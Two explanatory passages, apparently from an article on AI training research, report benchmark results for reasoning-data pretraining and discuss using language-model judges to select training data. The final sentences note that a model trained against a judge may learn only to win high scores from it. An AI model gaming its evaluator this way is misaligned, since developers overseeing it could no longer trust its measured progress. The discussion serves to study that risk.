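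One result looks more hopeful, with two caveats. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on reasoning data scored 72.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects, while the control scored 41.1%. However, the control seems to have got worse during that later training. Its average on MMLU and a harder version of it was 47.1% after pretraining and 38.9% at the end, although the testing methods differed. In addition, about a quarter of the main reasoning dataset covered science and general subjects, so the gain may not have come from mathematics or code.

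Another option is to use a language model as the judge. Gureja and colleagues found that solutions chosen by language-model judges were about as useful for training as solutions chosen by good tests. The judges and the tests agreed on only about a third of the selected data, so the judges may have selected for qualities that the tests don't measure. This is encouraging, but the researchers could confirm the benefit only because code benchmarks include tests. A developer who used a judge to train a model on history essays would have to pay historians to read a sample to find out whether the essays were improving or the model was only learning to get high scores from the judge.
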